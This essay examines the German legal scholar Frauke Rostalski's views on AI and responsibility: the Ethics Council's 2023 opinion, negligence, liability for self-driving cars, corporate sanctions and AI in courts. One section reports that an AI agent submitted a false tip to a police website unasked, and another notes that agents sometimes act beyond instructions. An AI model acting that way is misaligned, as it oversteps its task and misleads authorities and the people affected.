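# Frauke Rostalski on AI, responsibility and criminal liability

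## Rostalski's career and the German Ethics Council's 2023 opinion on AI

Frauke Rostalski is a German professor of criminal law and legal philosophy who writes about what happens to responsibility when people hand tasks to artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system can injure someone without any intent, and often without anyone having foreseen exactly what it would do. Lawyers and philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a system causes harm and no person properly bears responsibility for it. Rostalski has worked on this problem alone, with co-authors, and as a member of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), an independent expert body that advises the German government and parliament. Her own contribution is hardest to identify in the Council's opinion on AI of 20 March 2023, "Mensch und Maschine" ("Human and Machine").

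According to her curriculum vitae (*Lebenslauf*) of September 2021, Rostalski was born in 1985, studied law in Marburg and took a doctorate in law in 2011 with a thesis on the role of a person's inner attitudes in criminal law. In 2017 she completed both the post-doctoral thesis that German universities traditionally expect of future professors and a second doctorate, in philosophy, at Jena. The post-doctoral thesis proposes a single concept of the criminal act for all criminal law. The philosophy thesis examines the argument from naturalness in debates about biotechnology.

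Rostalski took up her chair at the University of Cologne on 1 August 2018. A month later she joined a working group on responsibility, AI and machine learning at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, where she stayed until July 2021. Her short 2019 article "Verantwortung und KI" ("Responsibility and AI") is among the earliest AI titles in her list of publications. From 2019 she also led the legal side of a project to certify AI applications, and an essay for the Academy on how technology influences human decisions followed in 2020. She joined the German Ethics Council in April 2020, was reappointed for a second term in October 2024, and remains a member.

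### The Council and its commission

The Ethics Council Act, a federal statute of 2007, governs the Council. The president of the Bundestag, the German parliament, appoints members for four years and may reappoint them once. The Bundestag proposes half of the members and the government proposes the other half. Members may not sit in a parliament or a government. In an interview distributed by idw, a German science news service, a person who served on the Council during the pandemic complained that it always had too many lawyers and too few people with interdisciplinary training.

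The Deutscher Ethikrat's statutory task is to prepare opinions and recommendations for political and legislative action, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). These are not binding, so Parliament can ignore them, and courts need not defer to them more than to any other expert text.

"Mensch und Maschine" began in October 2020, when Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, asked the Council for a multidisciplinary opinion on the ethics of the relation between humans and machines. The Bundestag already had a study commission on AI, but it wanted a more fundamental basis for the political debate, according to the project page for the German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines*. The Council deliberated for more than two years and published the opinion less than four months after the release of ChatGPT.

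The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023) contains little law. In the short version, the Council expressly turns away from the legal framework and bases its analysis on philosophical concepts. The opinion has no chapter on courts or criminal liability, the two subjects on which Rostalski has written most about AI under her own name.

### From intelligence to responsibility

The German Ethics Council's argument in *Humans and Machines* (2023), the English version of the summary, starts from the word "intelligence". The Council notes that psychologists treat intelligence as a hypothetical construct, which nobody observes directly. A test creates situations in which people's behaviour counts as more or less intelligent under a definition chosen beforehand. The Council therefore suggests treating the "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" as a metaphor that still needs explaining.

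It then distinguishes narrow, broad and strong AI. Narrow AI simulates human abilities in one domain and broad AI does so across many, so they differ only in degree. The Council regards strong AI as different in kind because it would have mental states, insight and emotions. Even a perfect simulation of human thinking would not be strong AI under this definition.

In the Council's view, reason requires more than intelligence. Theoretical reason aims at true judgements, and the Council sees some similarity here between humans and AI systems, which also process information, learn and draw inferences. But it thinks existing systems lack intentionality (the directedness of a thought at something), reference to a reality outside language, and an understanding of meaning. Practical reason aims at responsible action over a whole life. According to the Council, this requires eight abilities, including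 empathy, weighing conflicting values, justifying one's moral judgements, and controlling one's impulses well enough to act on those judgements. A machine might imitate some of these abilities individually, but the Council argues that in humans they depend on one another and on having a body, an upbringing among other people and a culture.

The Council next defines action, a term it reserves for behaviour that is purposive, intended and controlled. If machines have no intentions, they do not act in this sense, however complex their operations. The Council describes responsibility, which follows from action, as a relation between five elements: who is responsible, for what, to whom, before which authority and under which norm. In an example not taken from the Council, a radiologist may be responsible for a missed tumour, to the patient, before a court, under the duty of care. Software cannot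 be the responsible party, because only natural persons capable of action can bear moral responsibility. The people behind the system must bear it, in their different roles and sometimes through an institution.

The Council's argument depends almost entirely on its denial that machines act intentionally. More capable machines do not refute it by themselves, because the Council concedes that machines may handle demanding tasks flexibly and bring about real changes. But the Council introduces the denial as an assumption, saying that talk of machine action makes no sense if one supposes that machines have no purposes. It also defends its narrow concept of action partly on practical grounds, because it wants to avoid inflating the number of things that count as actors. This is a reason for choosing a vocabulary, and someone who doubts the premise about intentions will find it a weak argument.

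The Council also makes its claims with varying confidence. In one place it speaks only of the systems available so far, in another it calls it "questionable" whether machines could ever take part in a practice guided by reasons, and in the closing part it states without qualification that software has neither theoretical nor practical reason.

The main opposing view is functionalism, which holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between inputs, other states and behaviour, so a computer could in principle have one. The Council objects that outward behaviour does not reveal felt experience. Alan Turing had already answered this kind of objection in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test. He pointed out that nobody has direct access to another person's experience either, but we politely assume that other people think, so anyone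 who demands more from a machine needs to explain why.

The Council's second argument is John Searle's Chinese room. A person in a closed room follows an instruction manual and hands out correct Chinese answers without knowing any Chinese. Searle concluded that carrying out a program is not enough for understanding. The Council goes further and attributes the knowledge of Chinese to whoever wrote the manual. This fits a program written by hand better than a trained neural network, because nobody wrote the rules by which the network answers. The Council itself says earlier in the opinion that even trained staff with full access to the code cannot readily follow the strategies such systems develop.

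A defender of the opinion would do better to drop the Chinese room argument and answer Turing with the Council's account of embodied reason. We credit other people with minds partly because they talk sensibly, but also because they have bodies like ours, can be hurt, and grew up in a shared form of life. A machine that talks sensibly gives us only the first of these reasons. This reply explains why treating people and machines differently need not be arbitrary, though it does not prove that machines lack intentions.

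The dispute may matter less for liability than it seems. If the functionalist is right and some system does have intentions, the system might share in responsibility, but its manufacturer, operator or user would not necessarily lose theirs.

### The delegation test

Because machines cannot take over responsibility, the Council asks how delegating tasks to them affects the people who can. Its central term is authorship, the experience of being the originator of one's actions and, in a wider sense, of one's own life. Delegating a task to a machine may expand or diminish a person's authorship. In the most extreme case, the machine replaces the human action.

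Replacement is not wrong in itself, because a person who decides to hand over a task exercises authorship in doing so. The ethical question is how the transfer affects other people, above all those the system now produces decisions about. The same system can therefore pass the test for one group and fail it for another, and the Council offers no formula for combining the results. It asks for special regard to vulnerable and disadvantaged groups and leaves the rest to judgement in context. The test is therefore more useful for identifying who loses by a system than for deciding whether the loss is acceptable.

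The Council also worries about gradual losses. Because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, a tool that officially only supports a decision can end up determining it. The Council therefore recommends that in all fields AI should support decisions and not replace them, and that identifiable people at the end of the technical procedure must have the authority to decide and a duty to answer for the result.

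The test can give different results in the four fields. In medicine, AI can detect tumours earlier and free doctors from routine work, which expands what both doctors and patients can do. The Council wants all relevant patient groups to have access to applications that careful studies have shown to be superior. It also warns that doctors may lose skills they no longer practise, and it rejects replacing doctors completely, even where staff are short.

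In schools, the Council objects less to a tutoring program for one defined part of the curriculum than to systems that take over large parts of teaching. Here too, it rules out replacing the teacher. At the end of 2023 it held an online discussion of ChatGPT in the classroom, which drew more than 1,000 viewers.

The evidence is least settled on public communication. Algorithms that select posts help users find what they want, but may also narrow what they see and spread material that provokes anger. The Council admits that the data on the size of these effects are unclear and partly contradictory. Some of its recommendations, such as giving independent researchers access to platform data, would help improve the evidence. It also recommends feeds without personalised selection, and possibly a European platform under public-service responsibility, which would widen choice whatever the research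 finds.

### Public administration, worked through

Administration is the field nearest to Rostalski's own subjects, since it includes probation, welfare and policing. For example, a social worker judging whether a child is in danger might receive a risk estimate from a program. The German Ethics Council thinks the estimate can support or correct the social worker's intuition. But a social worker who adopts it unchecked is less the author of the decision. The family may lose more, because a biased estimate can limit their options without good reason. People who need help also benefit from working out with a professional what they need, and a program that classifies them from data can cut that conversation short, even if its statistics improve.

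The Council cites as a cautionary example Austria's AMAS, a system that calculates job seekers' prospects of returning to work. Critics objected that it served a restrictive fiscal policy, while a welfare service ought to start from the needs of the individual. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, because it concerns the system's purpose. The Council also sees a limit on algorithms in German law, where weighing consequences is never enough on its own to determine what is lawful, because individuals have some unconditional claims to protection. An algorithm cannot settle conflicts involving these claims by calculation.

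The Council makes nine recommendations. The more deeply a decision affects someone's legal position, the more officials must question standard categories and look at the individual case. Authorities should set binding quality criteria for software, document the methods in use and review how they buy software. Staff who use a system need to know its limits and likely distortions. The people affected must be able to inspect the basis of a decision and object to it effectively, and the state must be able to give reasons for its actions. The Council also wants a public debate on whether a given problem calls for a technical solution at all, and asks that software not displace the professional standards of social work, such as planning help together with the person concerned.

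The Council's most inventive proposal concerns automation bias. An official who departs from a program's suggestion usually has to explain why, so following it is easier. The Council recommends only examining whether to reverse this, so that the official would have to justify following the suggestion. The reversal would change the incentive directly, whereas a general warning to stay critical would probably have little effect. But officials under time pressure could paste in a standard sentence, and where a program is more accurate than its users, the rule might push them towards worse decisions.

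The Council asks for a careful balance in policing between better prevention and the risks to privacy and equal treatment. Software that predicts offences by particular people is especially contested, because an error affects someone who has done nothing wrong. The Council adds that a state under the rule of law could not prevent every breach of the law anyway.

### Rostalski's part in the opinion

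That last remark is close to a theme of Rostalski's. Her 2019 article "Brave New World" discusses the dream, or nightmare, of punishing every offence in the digital age. The record does not show that she wrote the passage on policing, however. Four other lawyers sat on the Council in 2023, and the idea is familiar in liberal criminal law.

The documents connect people other than Rostalski with the drafting. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's annual report, the philosophers Judith Simon and Julian Nida-Rümelin were spokesperson and deputy spokesperson of the working group "Mensch und Maschine". They presented the opinion to the press with Alena Buyx, the Council's chair. The acknowledgements in the opinion's full text, *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), list one further participant in the group, the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann, who stayed on as an external member after leaving the Council.

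Rostalski is listed as a Council member. Her curriculum vitae of September 2021, when the working group was active, lists her seat on the Council but not membership in the group, which is weak evidence that she was not part of it. The chapters are unsigned.

The opinion contains no dissenting vote, although the Ethics Council Act allows members who disagree to say so in the text. It does report two disagreements without naming the members involved. Some members would ban software that monitors pupils' attention or emotions in schools, while others would allow it in future if it demonstrably improved learning and left privacy and autonomy acceptably intact. Some members also want to extend the media-law rules on plurality, neutrality and objectivity to the news functions of social platforms. There is no record of which side Rostalski took in either case. She belonged to the body that issued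 the opinion, but no single passage in it can be attributed to her.

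## Who is criminally liable when an AI system causes harm

The Ethics Council held that only people can be responsible for what a machine does. A criminal court must also decide which person, if any, is liable. German law sets strict rules for this decision, and Rostalski has her own theory of the most important one, negligence.

### Guilt, negligence and permissible risk

German criminal law punishes only personal guilt, which means the accused must have done something wrong that they could have avoided. A court may not convict someone just because the harm was severe or because they were nearest to the machine.

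Most offences also require intent. Under section 15 of the Criminal Code, negligence is punishable only where a statute expressly says so. Negligent killing (section 222) and negligent injury (section 229) are offences, but the code does not define negligence, as Schultze notes in *Die Berücksichtigung von Sondernormen bei der strafrechtlichen Fahrlässigkeit im Licht des Strafverfassungsrechts*, and courts and scholars have supplied the definition. On the usual view, a court first asks what a careful person in the same role would have done. It then asks whether the accused, with their own abilities, could have met that standard and foreseen the result. *Die Bedeutung von „Können“ bei Fahrlässigkeit*, an essay on what "being able to" means in negligence, treats this personal foreseeability as the counterpart of intent in intentional crimes.

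Foreseeability is the hardest requirement of negligence to apply to AI. The accused need not have foreseen every detail, only the result and the rough course of events, so a lot depends on how specifically a court describes them. Every developer can foresee that software will sometimes make a serious mistake, so a description that general would make them all negligent. Perhaps no developer could foresee that it would mistake a man pushing a bicycle for a plastic bag, and a court that required that much detail would find no one negligent. A court needs a description in between, such as a type of failure that there had already been signs of.

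Permissible risk also limits criminal liability. The law allows driving, even though it kills people every year, because driving is worth the danger. A driver who follows the rules and still hits someone has committed no offence. Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether the risks of useful autonomous systems could be permissible in the same way, in which case nobody would be liable.

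Companies cannot commit crimes under German law. The authorities can fine a company under the Regulatory Offences Act, but normally only if a manager has committed an offence, such as failing to supervise staff.

### Negligence as the breach of a personal conduct norm

Rostalski developed her theory partly alone and partly with her academic teacher, Georg Freund. She became co-author of his textbook on the general part of criminal law with its third edition in 2019. The book distinguishes conduct norms, which require or forbid certain behavior, from sanction norms, which attach a punishment to the breach. In a review of *Freund/Rostalski, Strafrecht Allgemeiner Teil, Personale Straftatlehre*, Schneider (2020) traces the distinction to Jeremy Bentham and, in Germany, to the jurist Karl Binding.

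Freund and Rostalski make the conduct norm unusually specific. According to Freund (2019), in *Determinación legal de la punibilidad en los delitos imprudentes*, "you shall not kill" is only an intermediate product, because it does not specify how fast a driver may go when visibility is poor. In Freund's account, citizens must themselves work out the norm for their particular situation and then follow it. Because the norm restricts the driver's freedom, it must be proportionate, meaning that it must serve a legitimate purpose, such as protecting life, and be suitable, necessary and appropriate for that purpose. Most conduct norms also need a second justification, the special responsibility of the person they bind. Drivers must brake for pedestrians because they control a source of danger, and parents must feed their child because they have a duty to protect it.

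The court looks at the situation from the defendant's point of view before the harm, and may not use what people learned afterwards. This matters for AI because a failure often looks obvious once investigators have found it in the logs.

Rostalski's own contribution is to put negligence at the centre of the theory. The title of her 2016 article calls it the basic form of every breach of a conduct norm, and in the textbook it is the foundation of every offence. A murderer and a careless driver both break a norm that protects life, and the murderer's intent makes the breach more serious. Her list of publications also includes a 2018 essay on the "objective impossibility" of wrongful conduct without guilt. The majority might say that an overwhelmed trainee acted wrongly but without guilt. If there is no wrong without guilt, the trainee broke no norm, because the law cannot require what the trainee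 could not do. Either way the trainee is not criminally liable, and the court should look at whoever gave a trainee the job.

Rolf Dietrich Herzberg, one of the theory's prominent critics, objects that he sometimes cannot find any norm that exists before the criminal law does, as Schneider reports. This is a difficulty with new technology, where engineers have no settled practice to show them how much testing is enough and a judge may write the rule after the accident. Freund answers that punishment requires a norm that was already justified when the person acted, so the criminal law can never surprise an innocent person. I doubt this is much comfort to an engineer who had to work out the norm alone. Published technical standards would help more, as would the duties in the EU's AI Act, which a court can use as evidence of the care required.

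### Rostalski on automated cars

Rostalski published the article "Verantwortung und KI" in 2019. Soon afterwards, she and Kuhli asked in their *Call for Papers* for a conference on norm theory in the digital age which actors bear legal responsibility or "guilt" (the quotation marks are in the original). Rostalski and Weiss (2023) wrote *Künstliche Intelligenz und strafrechtliche Verantwortung*, a 32-page chapter on criminal responsibility in a handbook on financial technology law. Rostalski's own positions are easiest to identify in *Verkehrssicherheit und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), the slides of a talk on road safety. The slides consist of keywords, so the reasoning given here for her positions is a reconstruction.

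Rostalski's first position, on quality standards, is that automated cars should be measured against the average road user, and not by the number of road deaths alone. These two measures can give different results. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, and a small group of drunk or speeding drivers causes 40 of those deaths. An automated fleet that killed 80 people in the same traffic would save 20 lives. But if ordinary sober drivers had done all the driving, they might have killed little more than 60, so the fleet would still drive worse than most people.

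The obvious objection is that 20 more people would die without this fleet. Rostalski's remarks on dilemmas suggest a possible reply. She reads the German Road Traffic Act as allowing a car to swerve into an uninvolved person and to take the number of lives into account. She opposes this with an "individualistic" conception of the state and the maxim *casum sentit dominus*, which says that an accidental loss stays with the person it strikes. On this view, a pedestrian's claim to protection does not shrink because strangers elsewhere are safer. This position is coherent, but 20 deaths weigh heavily against it, and the people who would die also have a claim to protection as individuals.

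In its joint recommendations, *Verantwortungsvoller Einsatz von KI?* (Ammon, Dössel and colleagues, 2021), Rostalski's Academy working group accepts that forgoing AI can be irresponsible where it performs better than people. The two statements are compatible if "better" means more than a lower death toll.

Rostalski's slides raise two problems for criminal law. The first is the "black box", which she marks with a question mark. If nobody can explain why a system failed, a court may be unable to establish guilt. The second is a lack of endangerment offences, which punish someone for creating a danger whether or not harm follows.

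Her remarks on risk in other fields are more tolerant. In *Masernimpfpflicht* (2022), a Verfassungsblog post on compulsory measles vaccination, she criticised a growing unwillingness to accept even long-familiar health risks and called for a debate on the limits of permissible risk. It would be rash to apply this view to AI, because a new machine's failures are not a familiar risk and a pedestrian exposed to that risk did not choose to take it.

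### An automated car kills a pedestrian

The following case is invented, and the application of German law to it is not Rostalski's. On a wet night, a driverless taxi kills a man who is pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected him but classified him as something that did not require braking. To convict under section 222, a court must identify a person who breached a duty of care, could have foreseen such a death, and would have prevented it by acting properly.

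If an engineer developing the software saw in tests that it often missed people with bicycles in the rain, and approved it anyway, she is probably guilty of negligent homicide. Her colleague who wrote the route planner is probably not, because people who divide up work may rely on one another to do their parts properly unless they have reason for doubt.

The manufacturer is a company, so the court must look at its managers. They have to test the product before sale, monitor it afterwards and recall it if it proves dangerous. The leading case is the Federal Court of Justice's leather spray judgment of 1990, which upheld convictions of managers who kept selling a spray after customers had reported breathing problems. Although nobody had identified the harmful ingredient, the court accepted that the spray had caused the injuries because it could rule out other explanations. This makes the black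 box problem somewhat less serious. A prosecutor need not explain how a neural network works internally if managers knew that the car kept failing to detect cyclists and left it on the road.

The taxi operator may have left a camera dirty for weeks, but this neglect did not cause the man's death if the software would have misclassified him even with a clean camera. The operator's remote supervisor is liable only for failing to respond to a warning that left time to act.

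A user in the back seat of a fully self-driving car has no controls and no duty to watch the road. If a car lets the driver hand over control on the motorway but may signal them to take it back, a driver who sleeps through the signal could be criminally liable.

In a different version of the case, the tests were good, the sensors were clean, and nobody had any sign of the fault. If putting the car on the road was itself permissible, no one has broken a conduct norm and no one is guilty, which leaves a responsibility gap in the strict sense. A comparison with Rostalski's average road user could decide whether the risk was permissible. If any ordinary driver would have seen the man, good overall statistics should not be enough to show that it was.

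### An AI agent files a false report

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. Fortune reported this in October 2026, in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip". American law governs the real incident, but suppose an AI agent did the same in Germany.

Two offences could apply. Section 145d of the Criminal Code covers people who invent a crime or mislead the authorities about who took part in one, and section 164 covers those who falsely accuse a particular person. Both require the offender to know that the claim is false (*wider besseres Wissen*, "against better knowledge"). Negligence is not enough, nor is thinking that the claim may be false and not caring.

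A developer may know that such agents sometimes do things nobody asked for. The manufacturer's managers may have released the agent too early, and the operator may have given it unrestricted internet access. Each may have been careless, but none knew of this false tip, and neither did a user who asked only for research. A user who told the agent to send a tip they knew to be false would be guilty, just as if they had posted it in a letter. Without such a user, nobody is punishable. That would change if the police acted on the tip and injured someone, because negligent injury is an offence.

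Here the operator may well have broken a conduct norm, which nobody did in the case of the blameless taxi, but no sanction norm covers the breach. Someone is responsible, so this is a gap in punishment rather than a full responsibility gap.

### Is the gap a defect?

Fateh-Moghadam (2019), in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht*, draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's observation that people interpret an event as either a natural occurrence or somebody's purposeful action. The bad effects of a natural occurrence are a misfortune, and only those of a purposeful action can be a wrong. Fateh-Moghadam argues that self-learning machines blur this distinction because they look like actors but their status remains disputed.

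The death in the taxi case where no one was at fault is a misfortune in this sense. Convicting an engineer who did everything right would violate the guilt principle, so the principle requires this gap in criminal liability.

The guilt principle would allow the legislature to make it an offence for an operator to carelessly let an AI agent give false information to the police. The legislature has good reason not to punish careless reports in general, because people should be able to tell the police about a suspicion without risking prosecution if they turn out to be wrong. But that reason hardly applies to someone who lets unsupervised software file reports on a police website. A narrow rule for automated reports would therefore be defensible, though a regulatory fine would probably be enough.

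An endangerment offence would cover more cases, because it could punish managers for releasing a car below the required standard even if the car had not killed anyone. Prosecutors would not have to prove why a particular crash happened. Kızılırmak considers such an offence for putting dangerous products on the market. But it needs a clear standard of what counts as too dangerous, or developers will not know what the law requires until they are on trial.

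Victims also need compensation, which does not depend on anyone's guilt. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for its defects even if they were not at fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew its separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive in 2025, so national law still largely governs claims based on fault.

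### Punishing machines, manufacturers or companies instead

Some scholars would rather rethink the concept of guilt than accept gaps in criminal liability. Simmler and Markwalder (2017), in *Roboter in der Verantwortung?*, reopened the debate about the functional concept of guilt with robots in mind. On this concept, which the criminal lawyer Günther Jakobs made prominent, society ascribes guilt to uphold a norm that someone has called into question, rather than discovering it as a fact about that person's inner life. If people one day expect robots to obey norms as they expect each other to, a robot's breach might call for the same response. Simmler and Markwalder (2018), in *Guilty Robots?*, accordingly see potential for AI to transform ideas of personhood and culpability.

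Rostalski cannot dismiss this argument as foreign to her approach, because Freund also cites Jakobs for the idea that a conviction contradicts the offender's breach. But her theory of punishment suggests a reply. According to the textbook passage Schneider quotes, Rostalski holds that punishment confirms the offender's status as an equal in law. On this view, a robot has no such status to confirm, and punishing it would not create one. A functionalist can answer that society grants this status and could extend it to robots. The disagreement is then about whether equality before the law is granted or recognised, which technical progress in robots will not settle. Rostalski's Academy working group sided with recognition, at least for responsibility. Ammon and colleagues report that all members agreed that responsibility presupposes a rational subject.

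Möllenbeck's 2025 dissertation on criminal law for machines starts from the public's need to punish. According to a review by Schiemann (2026), Möllenbeck accepts that AI cannot commit offences under present law, but sees a "retribution gap" because this need goes unmet, and asks whether a separate penal statute for AI would be possible and useful. The need is real, and ignoring it could push courts to convict whichever human is closest to the harm. But wanting to punish someone does not make anyone guilty, and switching off a machine that cannot understand the reproach would only imitate punishment.

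Widening criminal product liability would keep the focus on people. Ibold's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht* (2024) is devoted to the subject. Rostalski has long been interested in it too, and edited a volume with Freund on criminal responsibility for dangerous products after a symposium in 2013. The best argument for wider liability is that manufacturers have control, which Kızılırmak places "at the heart of liability". They choose the training data, run the tests and can often change the product after sale. But a manufacturer's knowledge may be scattered among hundreds of employees, none of whom knew enough to be guilty. Stricter duties to collect and pass on warnings would help, since a manager can be guilty of failing to set up a system for doing so. Lowering the requirement of guilt for manufacturers alone would be much harder to justify.

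Scattered knowledge is also the best argument for punishing the company itself. Germans have long disputed whether a criminal law built on guilt can punish companies, as Schiemann (2025) notes in a review of *Wolfgang Wohlers/Kurt Seelmann (Hrsg.): Schuldgrundsatz*. The government's 2020 draft of a corporate sanctions act, which parliament never passed, would have allowed sanctions of up to ten per cent of a large company's annual turnover. Rostalski criticised the draft in an article, calling the legislation "off track" in the title. Her theory suggests one possible objection, though not necessarily the one she made. If a conduct norm binds only those who can work it out and follow it, then only the people in a company can break it.

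The draft would not have closed either gap anyway. It allowed a sanction only if a human being had committed a criminal offence, just as the existing fines require an offence by a manager. No one committed a criminal offence in the blameless crash or the case of the false tip, so the company would not have been sanctioned either.

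## Handing decisions to machines, and the use of AI in courts

Beyond criminal liability, which begins with harm that has already happened, Rostalski has asked what people lose when they let a machine decide and nobody gets hurt. Her fullest answer is "Entscheiden im digitalen Zeitalter" ("Deciding in the digital age"), an essay she wrote alone for *Kompetent eigene Entscheidungen treffen?*, a booklet by Hermann, Rostalski and Stock (2020).

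### What past choices reveal

Digital assistants are meant to improve people's decisions and give them more free time. Rostalski doubts that they improve decisions, because their data describe the past. A program that has recorded years of a woman's purchases may predict that she will buy another black dress. But if a friend gives her a red one tomorrow, she may discover that she likes red. The program's data show what she used to want, and its prediction that she still wants it is only a guess. If she takes its suggestions as correct, she may never find out that she likes red.

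This claim was too strong even in 2020. Recommendation systems also learn from other customers, so they can suggest red to someone who has only ever bought black. Today's language models weaken the argument further, because the woman can tell them that she is tired of black. She cannot tell them about a taste she has not yet discovered, but the friend with the red dress was also guessing. Rostalski shows that a machine's suggestions are fallible, but not that they are worse than a person's.

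Rostalski sees a stronger case for using machines in medicine and law, where consistency is valuable. A program that looks for tumours on X-rays does not get tired or forget what doctors already know. Courts must treat like cases alike, and software could help them do it. But both fields also progress by discarding earlier beliefs, so she sees a danger in a program that learns from old law.

Her example is section 175 of the Criminal Code, which punished sex between men in various forms until 1994. A neural network trained on it might infer that the law is generally allowed to disadvantage people for their sexual orientation. It might then apply that inference to sentencing, employment disputes or even damages for a broken object. Parliament can repeal the section, but the inference may survive in the network, where nobody can find and remove it. Rostalski had made this point in a 2019 article,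 "Legal Tech now and then". She also wrote about technology in legal decision-making in "Iudex ex machina?" ("A judge from the machine?"), published in 2020.

Part of this does not apply to current systems. A lawyer can give a language model the statute now in force, and the model can explain why the old section was unjust, which Rostalski thought such a program could not do. The hidden inference is harder to rule out. A model might explain equality before the law correctly and still propose a slightly higher sentence for a gay defendant. Testers could look for this by submitting the same case twice and changing only the defendant's sexual orientation.

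Nobody can run that test on a human judge, because the judge would remember the first case. Rostalski thinks people have a different advantage, since they can disclose their reasons and correct them. Research cited in her own earlier work, *Smart Sentencing* (Rostalski and Völkening 2019), gives grounds for doubt. Some of the reasons that judges wrote into their judgments had no apparent effect on the sentence, and some supposedly mitigating ones were associated with higher sentences.

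### Delegation and freedom

Rostalski does not object to saving time with a fridge that orders milk or a program that finds an old file for a lawyer. She objects to handing over decisions that matter. She argues that people express and shape who they are by deciding, so someone who lets a machine choose their partner or their political news gives up part of that process. Choosing to use the machine does not make up for this. A reader who picks a personalised news feed has chosen how the news is selected, but has not decided that everything the feed leaves out is uninteresting.

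Rostalski also worries that a doctor who sees the software outperform her may stop trusting her own judgement, lose the skill through lack of practice, and eventually fail to notice when the software is wrong. She fears for democracy too, because people who no longer see themselves as authors of their lives may become indifferent and easy to manipulate. The Ethics Council later built its delegation test on the same idea of authorship.

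The worry about skills is the best of these arguments, because researchers can test it and it doesn't depend on any particular view of the self. Anyone who makes the argument from authorship has to explain why people can follow a doctor's or lawyer's advice without losing themselves. One answer is that people can ask the doctor or lawyer for reasons and disagree, but they can now do that with a chatbot too. Rostalski concludes that technical aids have proved useful in a very small area at most, but her own examples from medicine suggest that the area is larger.

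Rostalski's article "Brave New World" discusses how machines can also restrict freedom by enforcing the law too well. In 1968 the sociologist Heinrich Popitz gave a classic reason to fear complete enforcement, which is that norms depend partly on people not knowing how often others break them. If the police exposed every petty theft and minor tax fraud, people might conclude that hardly anyone obeys the law. Rostalski's theory of conduct norms suggests another reason, though this is a reconstruction. Under this theory, citizens are supposed to work out what they must do and do it, and a state that watches everyone treats them as people who will not. Both reasons are mainly objections to total surveillance and the automatic punishment of trivial offences. Neither is a strong objection to solving more rapes, since those offences have victims even when they go undetected.

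### Three levels of AI in court

The Free Democrats in North Rhine-Westphalia called for a broad public debate before the state government settled its AI strategy for the justice system, and the state parliament's legal committee held a hearing. In her expert opinion of 4 October, *Stellungnahme als Sachverständige in der Anhörung des Rechtsausschusses des Landtags Nordrhein-Westfalen*, Rostalski (2023) supported holding the debate and sorted the uses of AI by their influence on the judgment.

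The lowest level is court administration, such as managing claims, transcribing hearings and summarising the facts of a case. At the next level, decision-support systems help a judge apply the law to a particular case. At the highest level, decision-replacing systems issue binding decisions themselves.

Even the lowest level can be harmful. A summary that leaves out a witness's hesitation may influence the judge more than an open suggestion would, because the judge does not know that anything is missing. The AI Act classes systems that help courts research facts as high-risk, and it seems better to view summaries this way.

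Rostalski expects AI to make court proceedings faster and lower their costs, which could help people who now cannot afford to sue. She also mentions equality of arms, since law firms already use software to produce huge numbers of written submissions in mass litigation, and courts without similar tools may be unable to cope. Software might also reduce the effect of a judge's prejudices.

The software might also introduce new biases. If its training data are skewed, it may discriminate, contrary to the guarantee of equality in Article 3 of the Basic Law, the German constitution. Even a forecast that is sound for a group can be wrong for an individual defendant. Whether software makes a court fairer therefore depends on the particular system and the judges it assists. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Recht*, a working group's white paper, Rostalski and Janal cite as a warning the American program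 COMPAS, which estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its forecasts with what happened in about 7,000 Florida cases and found that it rated Black defendants as higher risks. The manufacturer keeps the algorithm secret.

The next objection concerns secrecy and complexity. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and Rostalski takes this to mean that citizens must be able to understand each step of the proceedings. They cannot do this if a neural network has shaped the result and nobody can trace how.

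Her objection from judicial independence rests on automation bias. Article 97 makes judges independent and subject only to the law, but a judge who thinks the computer is probably right may follow it without being ordered to. This alone is a weak objection, since judges also defer to legal commentaries and remain independent. The objection is stronger when one considers who supplies the software. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview *Artificial Intelligence in the legal system*, Rostalski says that buying from private companies would make the courts dependent on them. She prefers systems built by the state, but notes that the executive usually controls the money. A justice ministry that may not tell judges how to decide could still influence them through the program it pays for. She therefore insists that no judge should have to use such a system or adopt its proposals.

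### Why Rostalski rejects the robot judge

Rostalski considers decision-replacing systems incompatible with the constitution's picture of a judge. Her opinion bases this partly on the wording of Article 97(2), which protects judges from dismissal against their "will" and refers to appointment for "life" and to "retirement", terms that fit only human beings.

The argument is weak on its own. When the Basic Law was written in 1949, its drafters had no reason to consider anything but human judges, so the wording shows that they assumed judges would be human, not that they meant to forbid alternatives. The paragraph also covers only judges with permanent full-time posts. Lay judges have no such posts and still decide criminal cases, so the paragraph cannot be a complete description of who may judge.

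Other provisions give stronger support for requiring a human judge. Article 92 entrusts judicial power to "the judges", which the white paper reads as requiring natural persons. In the interview, Rostalski relies on Article 101, under which nobody may be denied their lawful judge, traditionally a human being. Someone can still object that this tradition merely reflects old technology, but they would have to explain why none of the three articles requires a human judge.

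Every conviction carries a risk of error, however careful the court. Rostalski's best argument, which does not depend on wording, is that society can accept this risk only if the person who decides is an equal member of it. This fits her view that punishment confirms the offender's status as an equal in law. A defendant might reply that he would rather have the judge who makes fewer mistakes. The objection is serious, because if machines became much more accurate, it would be hard to tell an innocent prisoner that human error was preferable. But a human judge lives under the law she applies and can be called to account for breaking it, and greater accuracy would not replace that. Rostalski limits the argument to important decisions, above all in criminal law, so it leaves room for automating small civil claims.

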